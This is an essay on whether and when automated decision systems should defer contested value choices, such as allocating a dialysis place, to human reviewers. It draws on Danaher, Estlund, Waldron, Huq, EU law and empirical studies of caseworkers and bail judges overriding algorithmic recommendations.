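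According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They may persuade themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, which spares them distress but requires them to ignore the truth. They may accept the choice as theirs, which can build character but also exposes them to guilt and to unfair punishment from people who would have chosen differently. Or they may hand the choice to somebody else, as when two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field ask an arbitrator to do it. Someone still bears the burden, however, and it can fall mostly on a few people, as it has on the content moderators who look at disturbing posts so that the rest of us don't have to.

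A machine could take on the choice without suffering. But that advantage would disappear if people then looked for someone to blame, so Danaher concludes that we should sometimes accept that nobody is responsible. He limits this to tragic choices made by reliable systems that deal with the moral trade-offs involved. He also worries that people who delegate too often will lose the ability to make moral decisions.

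His argument implies that deferral often divides cases the wrong way round. The system decides the easy cases, which would distress nobody, and sends the tragic ones to whoever is on duty.

One objection is that a lottery would spare people just as well. Danaher agrees that drawing lots is often right when the considerations are finely balanced, but thinks that in other cases we want something that weighs them. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who hand a decision to a machine keep all their responsibility for the outcome, because they would have been responsible if they had decided for themselves and using a machine doesn't change that. Danaher answers that delegating can be blameless whatever the arbitrator or the machine then decides, and that nobody should have borne the blame for a tragic outcome in the first place. But both farmers agreed to the arbitrator, while the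 dialysis patients agreed to neither the machine nor the rota.

A better reply to Danaher is that he conflates blame with answerability. Most of the harms he describes, such as guilt, scapegoating and punishment, come from blame. As Baum and colleagues show, someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame, so the hospital could give the second patient an explanation while making it clear that nobody did anything wrong. Danaher could respond that the distinction will mean little to a reviewer who has to tell a dying man why she chose someone else. That is a fair point about how it would feel, but it mainly supports having the managers share the job of answering. According to Jotwell, a site that publishes reviews of legal scholarship, Danaher deals more with moral responsibility than with legal liability. He suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer serious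 unexpected harm, whether or not anyone is at fault.

Danaher also discusses "agency laundering", a term from Alan Rubel and colleagues for hiding one's own responsibility by handing a decision to something else. Their example is Facebook, which denied responsibility for anti-Semitic advertising categories by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In the dialysis case, an institution instead hides its responsibility by handing the decision to a person. Danaher says that if nobody ought to bear responsibility for a tragic choice, nothing of value gets laundered. But the second patient has an interest in knowing how the hospital decided, whether or not he wants to blame anyone. Danaher partly recognizes this, since he wants institutions to discuss openly whether to delegate a tragic choice before they do so. He is less keen on openness about the trade-offs themselves, and thinks an opaque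 system may sometimes be preferable.

### A test for laundering

Naming a reviewer is sometimes honest and sometimes misleading, so it would be useful to be able to tell which. Deferral launders a verdict if four conditions hold together:

1. The verdict turned on the assignment, meaning that another qualified reviewer who could have received the case would have decided it differently.
2. The record leaves this out.
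3. Other people rely on the record.
4. If they had known, they would have had the case reviewed, or would have had good reason to ask for a review.

The first two conditions ensure that there is something to hide and that someone is hiding it. The third requires someone to rely on the record, because an incomplete note misleads nobody if nobody reads it. That person may be a patient reading a letter or, less obviously, an engineer who trains the next version of the system on past verdicts. The fourth condition excludes omissions that make no difference, such as leaving out the rota when everybody already knows about it and accepts it. It has to include people who would have had good reason to ask for a review, because otherwise a hospital could pass the test by refusing all reviews.

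In the dialysis case, the result depends on what the hospital writes down:

| Condition | Record gives the reviewer's name and reasons | Record also gives the rota and the six–four split |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict turned on the assignment | Yes | Yes |
| Record leaves this out | Yes | No |
| Others rely on the record | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure would have prompted review | Probably | No longer hidden, so patients can ask |
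| Deferral launders the verdict | Probably | No |

The fourth answer in the middle column is only "probably" because it depends on how the second patient would react. A man who learns that four of the ten reviewers would have given him the place has an obvious reason to ask for the decision to be reconsidered. The reviewer may have done nothing wrong, and the managers may not have known about the split, but they are much easier to blame if they knew and didn't disclose it.

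Partial disclosure may not be enough. If the hospital says only that it assigns reviewers by rota, patients may assume that the reviewers generally agree. If it publishes only a yearly average, the second patient can't tell whether his own case was close. He needs to know both how the hospital chose the reviewer and how much her colleagues would have disagreed about a case like his.

Publishing the split wouldn't make the verdict less dependent on the rota, and it would sometimes embarrass the hospital. Four times in ten the reviewer on duty will favor the second patient, and the first patient will then see from the record that he lost although most of the reviewers would have chosen him. The reviewer can still give her reasons, but the managers will have to explain why her view prevailed over that of six colleagues.

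## Whether the reviewer has a right to decide

The managers' simplest answer appeals to legitimacy. The verdict may have depended on the rota, but the reviewer had the right to decide. Courts routinely rely on this principle. A tenant who loses before one judge still has to pay the rent, even if another judge might have ruled for him.

Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), explains why a right to decide can't come from being correct. If laws were legitimate only when they were correct, everyone who thought the majority had made a mistake would also deny having any duty to obey. Basing legitimacy on how the decision was made is more promising, because the losers can then accept the result while still thinking it wrong. Rousseau wanted outvoted citizens to go further and conclude that they had been mistaken.

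Estlund thinks nobody should have to surrender their moral judgment like that, even to a very reliable authority. Suppose you have a thousand cards, each with a moral statement on it, and you know that 999 of the statements are true. You draw one that says doctors may sometimes help patients to die. You could believe that the statement is almost certainly true and still not find it convincing. In the same way, the second dialysis patient has to accept that the verdict stands, but he can go on believing that his long wait should have counted for more.

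### Waldron on disagreement

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron built a theory of authority around disagreement in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). It starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics. Latham-Gambi (2020) explains in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* that these are two facts: people feel they need a common decision, and they disagree about what it should be. A hospital with one dialysis place is in much the same position, on a smaller scale.

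Waldron argues that giving the decision to whoever is most likely to get it right begs the question, because to identify that reviewer the hospital would already have to know whether years of life matter more than years of waiting. He accepts that treating people with equal respect involves outcomes as well as procedures, but thinks this broad idea of respect is "unusable in society's name", because people disagree about which outcomes are respectful. He thinks they can still share a fair procedure, and he favors majority voting after debate in a large and varied assembly.

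This theory partly supports the reviewer, because the place can't stay empty while everyone argues and there has to be a way to settle the matter without waiting for agreement. But the theory favours decisions by a large assembly, and she is one person on a rota. Waldron (2006) opposes letting even judges strike down laws that they think violate rights. *In Defense of Judicial Review*, which disputes his conclusion, quotes him as calling the process-related reasons "quite one-sided" against the courts. If a supreme court's claim to settle contested questions of rights is too weak, a hospital reviewer's claim looks weaker still.

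The reviewer's defender can reply that she isn't overruling anybody. The legislature or the hospital board left a question open, she answers it, and they can settle it themselves whenever they like. I think this is the right reply, but it makes her authority depend on somebody above her having left the question to her, ideally by a deliberate choice.

It also affects how she should go about deciding. Latham-Gambi argues that people owe the law respect because it represents the community's position, and that they owe it this respect even when they disagree about what that position is. His example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court had to decide whether a man who had murdered his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The judges agreed that justice was against the murderer, but they split over what the law required. The dissenting judge wrote that his conscience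 would readily accept the majority's view if the law allowed it.

A reviewer whose authority comes from the hospital should look for the hospital's view, not her own. But the hospital has no view on a contested question it has never settled.

### Estlund's coin toss

Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, concludes that fairness can't be the only thing that gives a majority vote its authority. If it were, a coin toss should have just as much authority, because nothing is fairer between two options. Hardly anyone thinks a parliament should toss coins, and Waldron agrees that it shouldn't.

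Waldron had seen the objection coming. He compared voting with a lottery that picks one person's view at random, and answered that voting gives each person a greater chance of determining the outcome. Estlund supplies the mathematics. With n voters, where n is odd, your vote is decisive if the other n − 1 split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of that is

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

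where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people out of a. In the lottery your chance is just 1/n. With nine voters, the figures are 27% for voting and 11% for the lottery.

Estlund accepts the arithmetic but rejects the argument. A coin toss treats everybody equally even though it gives nobody any chance of being decisive, so neither fairness nor equal respect explains why a bigger chance would be better. Each person's chance also falls as the group grows, so anyone who wanted to maximize it would want a tiny legislature, whereas Waldron wants a large one.

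The calculation also assumes that the other voters are evenly balanced. If each is 60% likely to favor the same side, then with 101 voters, voting and the lottery each give you roughly a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. With 201 voters, the lottery gives you about five times the chance that voting does. Waldron's reply therefore fails for large electorates in which one side has a clear lead.

There are better replies on his behalf. Voting tends to produce what most people want, while the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Latham-Gambi suggests that choosing at random, though not unfair, isn't something a community does together. Both replies distinguish voting from a coin toss, but they do little to support the reviewer's right to decide, because her verdict often goes against the majority view among her colleagues, who took no part in it.

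Estlund's own answer is that we value voting after debate partly because it tends to produce better decisions. On his account, a procedure is legitimate if it is fair and if people can defend it, on terms no reasonable citizen would reject, as better than chance at getting things right and the best available way of doing so. It can sometimes be wrong, and its defenders don't need to say in advance what the right answers are, just as a scientist can trust a method before knowing the result of the experiment.

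This could help the reviewer if contested value questions have better and worse answers that reasonable people find hard to see. A thoughtful person who has read the files might then do somewhat better than chance. But if both verdicts in the dialysis case are equally defensible, her judgment can't improve the choice between them, and her only advantage over the coin is screening out bribes and prejudice.

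### Queen for a Day

Estlund discusses a procedure close to a rota, called Queen for a Day, in which a randomly chosen voter decides each issue alone. He finds that his theory can't easily rule it out. The procedure is fair, and if most voters are better than chance, it will be better than chance too. A few wicked voters would make no difference to a majority vote, but under this procedure they would occasionally decide an issue. He thinks the occasional selection of a moral genius roughly makes up for that.

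Queen for a Day doesn't obviously take power away from anyone. A voter in a large election almost never changes the result, while under Queen for a Day somebody's choice always does. Estlund knew of no strong moral argument against it compared with ordinary voting. If majorities decided better, that would be a reason to prefer them, but he didn't think anyone had shown conclusively that they do.

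So one person picked by chance can have a decent claim to decide. But the hospital's rota differs from Queen for a Day in who can be picked. Every citizen is eligible to be queen, so the losers had the same chance of deciding as the winner. Neither dialysis patient could have been the reviewer, nor could their families or the taxpayers who fund the hospital. The hospital could fix this by drawing reviewers from the public, if it were willing to train them.

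Estlund also suggests that people could become eligible by declaring beforehand what they would decide, so that officials could count and publish all the declarations. A hospital that did this would show how the declarations were divided, and would no longer be laundering the verdict.

### What the losing patient could reasonably reject

Waldron and Estlund both think that authority must be justifiable to the people subject to it. Estlund calls this an anti-boss principle, meaning that nobody has authority over other people unless it can be reconciled with what they could reasonably accept. Unreasonable objections don't count, so a man who rejects every law that doesn't make him king has no veto.

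Estlund uses the principle against Waldron. If authority needs a basis that nobody can reasonably reject, and people can reasonably reject every view about fairness, then nothing has authority, including majority rule. Waldron suggested in reply that the state may still enforce laws against people who reasonably reject them, even if those people have no duty to obey. Estlund answers that this gives up the principle where it is needed. If enforcement doesn't need a justification that everyone could accept, the state could have enforced whatever it thought best without holding votes.

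The hospital faces a milder version of the same difficulty. It can't let every objection from a losing patient defeat the verdict, because somebody will always lose. "I would have won with a different reviewer" is not enough, since the other patient could say the same if he had lost. "Nobody with the right to do so gave this reviewer the choice between my claim and the other patient's" is a much more reasonable objection, and the hospital needs an answer to it.

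### Where a reviewer's authority could come from

A reviewer's right to decide could come from at least four sources. A publicly accountable body may have appointed her, the people affected may have agreed to her, a published mandate may give her the decision, or she may have a stake of her own in the case. Different kinds of decision-maker can claim different sources.

| | Accountable appointment | Consent | Published mandate | Own stake |
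|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Usually | Seldom | Yes | No, a stake disqualifies |
| Hospital consultant | Indirectly | From her own patient, not from his rivals | For medical questions | No |
| Contracted content moderator | Hardly | Users click to accept the terms | Partly, in the platform's rules | No |
| Ordinary user of an AI system | No | Only his own | No | Yes, in his own affairs |

The judge has the best claim to decide, because she holds a public office and the law defines her powers. Litigants rarely choose her, but they could have more say. Samaha notes that many American states let each side reject the first judge assigned to a case, and that the American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings, has the parties strike names off a list and rank the rest.

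A hospital could try this with its reviewers. It would work well if some of them were undecided, since each patient would strike the reviewers most firmly against him. If all ten had firm views, every reviewer would be unacceptable to somebody. Samaha also worries that giving litigants more control would leave popular judges with more of the work, and that a lazy judge might cultivate a bad reputation to get fewer cases.

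A consultant (a senior hospital specialist in Britain) usually gets her authority from expertise. That expertise qualifies her to judge who will live longer, but it doesn't settle how much longer life should count against a longer wait. Estlund argues that even if moral experts exist, their expertise wouldn't entitle them to rule, because reasonable people will always dispute who has it. The board may well have meant a mandate to "manage the dialysis list" to cover only the medical part. If it wanted the consultant on duty to weigh waiting against survival as she saw fit, it should have told her and the patients.

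Moderators who work for a contractor have a weaker claim to decide. The platform's published rules give them some authority over the cases those rules cover. But the rules usually don't fully cover contested cases, so a moderator who decides one is making policy for people who have never heard of her employer. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes the same problem among programmers. When they turn a vague policy into software, they may fill the gaps with their own judgments and so take over authority that belongs to the policymakers.

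When an AI assistant asks the ordinary user whether to spend his savings on a new roof or a long trip, he has an excellent right to decide, because it's his money and his life. This is true even though nobody appointed him, which makes him look like the worst qualified of the four. His claim weakens as soon as other people are involved. If he asks the assistant to help divide his late mother's belongings between himself and his sister, his stake makes him the wrong person to settle the matter alone, and the assistant doesn't solve the problem by handing the question back to him.

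Being human isn't one of the four sources. A hospital visitor is human but has no right to decide who gets the dialysis place. Conversely, an elected health authority could debate how much waiting should count, publish a rule and have software apply it. The software's decision would then have a respectable appointment and a clear mandate behind it, probably more than the reviewer's does. Legitimacy favors deferral only if a body with a right to settle the question has assigned it to the reviewer, within limits that the people affected can find out. A particular hospital may meet that condition, but not merely by adding a person to the process.

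### Whether anyone chose the mix of views

Samaha has a more ingenious argument for letting chance pick the judge. Judges differ in ideology partly because of how they got their jobs. In the federal courts, presidents nominate them and the Senate confirms them, so the mix of views on the bench reflects political choices. Assigning cases at random passes that mix on to litigants in roughly the same proportions, and someone who dislikes it can complain to the politicians. Assigning cases according to the parties' preferences would move some power over the courts from politicians to litigants and their lawyers.

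He admits that the reasoning is "parasitic", because random assignment is only as good as the appointments it follows. The reasoning also works better for ideology than for competence. The public might reasonably want judges with a range of outlooks, but hardly a range of abilities, and random assignment sends some cases to judges who are bad at deciding them. His partial answer is that, with random assignment, courts don't have to agree on what makes a good judge.

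It is unclear why anyone would want verdicts divided in proportion to judges' views. A legislature split sixty–forty passes the majority's bill every time, while a bench split sixty–forty gives the minority view four verdicts in ten. Samaha lists some possible reasons for wanting a mixed bench: it may fairly reflect changes in public opinion over time, share out positions of authority among social groups, encourage debate or let courts try different approaches. These are decent reasons for the system as a whole, but they won't console a litigant whose only case went to a judge who held the minority view.

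Samaha's argument also applies when political appointments change the mix of judges. If the government's choice of replacements for the immigration judges who have recently left is legitimate, the argument implies that random assignment should pass on the new mix as faithfully as the old one. Anyone who objects to that will have to criticize the appointments themselves.

The mix of views among hired reviewers seldom results from anyone's decision. A hospital recruits reviewers for their qualifications and willingness to work nights, and a moderation contractor recruits them for the languages they speak. Nobody decided that six of the ten dialysis reviewers should favor years of life. If two of those six moved away and their replacements favored waiting time, the majority would switch without anyone intending it. Assigning cases by rota reproduces the reviewers' mix of views in the verdicts,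 but doing so doesn't carry out anyone's decision about what that mix should be.

A publicly accountable board could give reviewers some of its own authority by surveying candidates about contested cases, deliberately choosing a mix of values, and publishing that mix. The board would first have to admit that it was hiring people for their values, which most employers would find uncomfortable.

### When the reviewer's values are not the deployer's

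A reviewer who gets her authority from the organization that runs the system should presumably pursue that organization's aims. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if she doesn't. Its example is an employment service whose leaders choose software to recommend who gets help such as training, while caseworkers make the final decisions. If nothing constrains the caseworkers, the leaders have no control over which values the service promotes. Deferral deliberately creates this situation, at least for the cases the system hands over.

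Tschiatschek and colleagues also ran a simulation on a standard set of 506 records about housing in the Boston area. A model predicted whether homes in an area were worth more or less than the midpoint, with penalties if its predictions were related to the area's racial makeup or tax rate. The size of each penalty represented how much the leaders cared about avoiding that relationship. A second model, with different penalties, played the caseworker. Even when the two models could differ on no more than 1% of decisions, a wide range of penalties was compatible with the results. The researchers take this to mean that leaders who allow even a few overrides hand over some of their power.

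I find the result less alarming than that. If very different values lead to the same decision in 99% of cases, then for most people it hardly matters whose values guide the decision. But deferral for uncertainty may well concentrate the remaining 1% among the cases the reviewer decides, and there it would matter a lot.

Another test is more worrying, because simulated caseworkers who "corrected" recommendations to match the recorded data tended to move the results away from the leaders' fairness goals. The data contained the old bias. An expert who sincerely does what has always worked can undo a policy in the same way without noticing. The caseworkers were computer models and random corrections, so the simulation shows how the problem could arise but not how often it does.

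Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a clear scope, telling them which values the organization wants to promote, and showing them how their colleagues are deciding. This is good advice if the organization has decided what those values are. In the dialysis case it has no settled view about waiting time, so the reviewer can neither go against that view nor claim to be carrying it out. Tschiatschek and colleagues also point out that the organization's leaders may themselves be unelected technocrats. If the leaders have no right to decide, the reviewer doesn't gain one by obeying them perfectly.

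### What the law requires

European law gives people a limited right to have a human involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, enacted in 2016 and in effect since May 2018, protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. As adopted, it has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legal authorization. Under the first two, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

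Deferring a case to a human reviewer largely satisfies the Article 22 right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, provided that the reviewer really decides. Article 22 doesn't specify how the organization should choose her, or entitle the losing patient to a different reviewer because the reviewer's colleagues would have disagreed.

American law has moved tentatively in a similar direction. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a computer-generated risk score can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge has to make that decision, but the ruling doesn't reduce how much the outcome depends on which judge hears the case.

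Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in areas such as employment and access to public services. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it. The stated purpose of this oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 requires a two-person check on some biometric matches but otherwise doesn't specify how many people should review a case.

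Another article requires organizations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and "authority". In context, "authority" seems to mean the power to intervene, such as permission to switch the system off. A reviewer could have all three and still have no particular right to decide between years of life and years of waiting.

Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

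### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that the law has recognized such a right, but no jurisdiction has defined it precisely or justified it clearly. He considers four possible grounds: that humans are more accurate, that people should be able to take part in decisions about them and hear reasons, that machines don't reason or treat people as individuals, and that automation harms society more widely. He concludes that none of them supports a general right.

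He argues in part that human and machine decisions are harder to separate than they look. People design the tools, choose the data and set the goals, so the dispute is about when humans get involved, not whether they do. The hospital's software would reflect human choices about waiting time even if it never deferred a case.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its predictions match how often things happen, so about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk of a bad outcome have one. He applies his argument to decisions that are made in large numbers and have enough past data for good predictions, such as those about welfare, hiring and bail.

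This limits what Huq can show about contested value questions. The hospital can calibrate its survival predictions, but not the weight it gives to waiting time. A right to a well-calibrated decision would guarantee the second patient an accurate prognosis, which he already has. Huq's argument therefore leaves room for a narrower right to have humans settle questions of value. Someone who believes in that right still has to argue for it and say which humans should decide, since a hospital board that writes a rule is made up of humans too.

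### Being accepted and being entitled

People may simply prefer a human decision, and institutions have reason to care about that. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* uses "legitimacy" in two senses, and an institution can have either without the other. The first is that people believe the institution is broadly in line with social values, and they will resist it if they don't. The second is that the institution is morally justified in using a machine at all.

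The examples of public unease that Huq collects are about belief, and some are weaker than they look. In a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. But patients in virtual care still see a doctor, so this is little evidence of who they want to make decisions. In the same year, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective program for finding dangerous water pipes under community pressure. It went back to having people choose, and they found far fewer. The residents may have had a right to that choice, but their preference didn't make people any better at finding the pipes.

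Finding pipes is also a factual task, and someone could trust a program with it while wanting a person to choose between two patients. The textbook chapter gives a reason to be careful even about that preference: institutions rarely leave high-stakes decisions such as hiring and lending to one person's discretion. Bureaucracies developed partly because individuals were inconsistent, and the chapter also calls it arbitrary to send cases to different people who are each consistent but disagree with one another. Someone who says she trusts "a human" with the dialysis place may be picturing an institution with rules and safeguards, when the decision would fall to whoever is on duty.

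A survey that asked only whether people prefer a human or a machine would miss this. If respondents trust the reviewer because they assume her colleagues would agree with her, their trust comes partly from what the record leaves out. A more informative survey would first tell them about the rota and the six–four split, then ask whether they still think she should decide.

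## Whether the reviewer knows something the system does not

People may also trust the reviewer because, unlike the software, she has met the patients and knows the local context. She picks up facts that never reach the file, knows how the people involved are connected, and understands what the community expects. No general rule can list all of this in advance, so two verdicts that look inconsistent on paper may differ because the cases differed. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who acts on wishes that a patient has told her about but nobody has entered in the records.

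If the reviewer's extra knowledge explains the verdicts, equally informed reviewers would agree, and step 1 of the laundering objection is false. But this reply works only when verdicts differ because the cases differ. If verdicts vary with the reviewer, the outcome still depends on who is on duty, however much she knows about the patients.

### The swap test

A hospital can use a swap test to check whether local context explains why reviewers reach different verdicts. It gives a second reviewer from the same place the same file and all the local information the first reviewer had, without telling her the first verdict. If the two still disagree, context isn't the reason, because both had the same information.

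Suppose the first patient in the dialysis case, who has more years to gain, lives far from the hospital and has told the reviewer on duty that the journey will soon be impossible. The file doesn't mention this. The reviewer gives the place to the second patient, and an auditor who saw only the file would assume the reviewer was one of the four who favor waiting time. But once they hear about the journey, all nine of the reviewer's colleagues choose the second patient too, including those who normally favor years of life. Deferral was useful here because the software would have given the place to someone who would soon be unable to use it.

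In a version of the case with no hidden fact, the reviewer has talked to both patients and passed on everything she learned, and her colleagues still split six to four. Her knowledge of the patients doesn't explain why one of them lost, though she may know them far better than any software could, and that may help her break the news kindly.

Both situations can produce the same hospital records, in which the patient with more years to gain gets the place 60% of the time. A swap test would tell the two situations apart. The figures below assume a large pool of reviewers, and the middle row uses the earlier example of reviewers who learn something by meeting the patients.

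| What lies behind the 60% | How often two equally informed reviewers disagree |
|---|---|
| A hidden fact, present in 40% of cases, that sways every reviewer | 0% |
| Hidden facts that give a 95–5 split in half the cases and a 25–75 split in the rest | 23.5% |
| A six–four split in every case, with nothing hidden | 48% |

One swap proves little, because two different reviewers from the hospital's ten would agree 47% of the time even with no hidden information. The hospital would have to try several cases. With five cases, the reviewers would agree on all of them only about 2% of the time.

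A defender of local context might say that some knowledge doesn't fit into notes, such as the impression a patient makes in conversation. In that case the second reviewer should meet the patient too. The reviewers could still disagree about facts if one believed the patient about the journey and the other didn't. So a failed swap test rules out local context as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers have different values.

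### When call workers caught the software's mistakes

Some of the best evidence that people have useful information of their own comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Using 11,802 calls, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions.

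Workers did not simply follow the faulty scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the software marked some calls for mandatory investigation and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers investigated 66% of all marked calls, but 57% of those marked by mistake.

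This is encouraging for the reply, though not all of what the workers knew was local. They had heard the call, which the software hadn't used, but they could also look up the correct version of the records it was misreading. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the score existed, and that newer staff might rely on it more. The results also pool all the workers, so they don't show whether any two would have treated the same call alike.

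A newer study, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), randomized access to a similar score in a trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of child-protection workers could see the score for some families but not for others. They investigated the same share of families either way, but children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Workers didn't just investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool freed them to discuss things it didn't cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

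The trial tested the effect of giving workers an algorithm's score, whereas deferral means handing some of the algorithm's decisions to a person. Letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done. They conclude that the workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. But about five people discussed each case, so this is weak support for leaving a decision to one reviewer.

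### When judges overruled the software

Human reviewers look much less impressive in studies of bail decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) explain in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that a bail judge's choice depends on predicting what a defendant would do if released, so bail is a good setting for comparing people with software. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, cite that work as showing that software can substantially outperform a judge working alone. They asked whether a judge who sees the software's recommendation and can overrule it does better still.

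Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the software's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one. The researchers compared each judge with the software at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if she predicts well. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

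Judges had detained some of those people, so nobody had observed how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this by relying on the fact that cases were assigned to judges more or less at random. Among defendants below a given score, they looked at how misconduct varied with judges' release rates, and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the software when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

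All the judges received the same kind of report on each defendant, including details that the software ignored. The better and weaker judges treated the information available to the software in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used the other details. In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain a low-risk defendant after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, a variation that clearly comes from the judge and not the case.

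Other influences on bail decisions have just as little to do with the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that adding a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) notes that recommendations changed judges' decisions even where the predicted risk stayed the same.

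However, these judges had very little local context. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes and seldom included questions to the defendant. A doctor who has treated both dialysis patients for a year knows much more. The bail results are strong evidence against assuming that extra information improves a decision, but weaker evidence about people who know the case well.

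### What these studies leave out

All of these studies measure people's decisions against a later outcome, such as an arrest or an injury. Bail suits this approach because the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues contrast bail with sentencing and college admissions, where decision-makers may have several aims, which makes it hard to measure whether their discretion helps. The same problem could arise with the dialysis reviewers, who have at least two aims.

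Bail does involve a question of values, namely how much risk justifies locking up someone who hasn't been convicted. But comparing judges with the software at the same release rate deliberately sets that question aside. Two judges who ranked defendants in the same order would count as equally skilled even if one released 70% and the other 90%.

The evidence therefore bears only indirectly on contested value questions. It shows that people sometimes have information the software lacks, and that many of them use it badly. It would be a little surprising if people who vary this much on questions with a checkable answer varied less on questions without one.

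### Inferring agreement from past decisions

Swap tests take staff time, and past records seldom contain ready-made ones. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, note that organizations often have only one expert's decision on each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) offer a way to infer from such records where experts would agree.

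They train a model to predict the expert's decision from the recorded facts alone. If the model is calibrated and gives one decision a probability of at least 95% in each of a group of cases, then experts made that decision in at least about 95% of those cases. If the cases had been assigned to experts at random, this would be good evidence that the experts agree.

But one reviewer may handle every night shift and always favor waiting time, in which case the model has only learned her habits. To guard against this, De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate how much each prediction would change if a single expert's past decisions counted for slightly more. They infer that the experts agree if no single expert's decisions would make much difference, or if the influence is spread over many experts and mostly moves the prediction in the same direction.

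Their version of deferral leaves the cases on which experts agree to people and lets the software advise on the rest. This makes sense in child protection because the software predicts whether a child will end up in foster care, which is only one sign of danger. Experts who all want to investigate may have noticed something that this outcome misses. The researchers tested the idea on 46,544 Allegheny calls from before the county used a score. A model trained on the workers' decisions was much better than one trained on foster care at identifying families who later received services or whose investigators confirmed the allegations, but much worse at predicting foster care.

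Agreement can also come from shared prejudice. In a simulation of emergency patients, De-Arteaga and colleagues made every expert refuse priority to all women, and a model trained on the experts' agreement learned the same bias. It ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a model that ignored the experts and learned from hospital admissions.

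When reviewers largely agree on a contested value question, it hardly matters who is on duty. Software could then also predict the verdict, so a hospital that defers such a case needs a reason other than uncertainty about what the reviewer would say.

Low predictability is harder to interpret. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not infer disagreement from it, because the model may just be poor. The experts may also be responding to facts missing from the record, as defenders of the reply from local context claim. A hospital could use its past decisions to set aside the cases on which reviewers agree, and then run swap tests on a sample of the others. If reviewers agree once they share information, the system should defer to someone who has that information or can get it. If they still disagree, the reviewer's knowledge of the case gives the hospital no reason to prefer her verdict to a colleague's.

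### Local knowledge and local values

Community norms complicate this, because a reviewer can know about a norm or apply it as her own standard. Suppose a word is a serious insult in one town and a friendly greeting in the next. A content moderator from either town has local knowledge of what the word means there, and one from far away would presumably judge a post the same way once somebody explained it. But two towns might agree about what a word means and still differ in how much rudeness they tolerate, which is a difference in local values.

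Swapping reviewers between towns can show whether they disagree because they know different things or because they have different values. If a reviewer from elsewhere reaches the local verdict after learning all the local facts, the original disagreement came from a difference in knowledge. If she still disagrees, and the reviewers within each town agree among themselves, the towns probably have different values.

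Local values can justify different answers in different places. One region might decide after public consultation to put waiting time first, while another puts years of life first. A hospital in the first region could tell a patient who was passed over that the people there had chosen that rule, provided they had the right to choose it.

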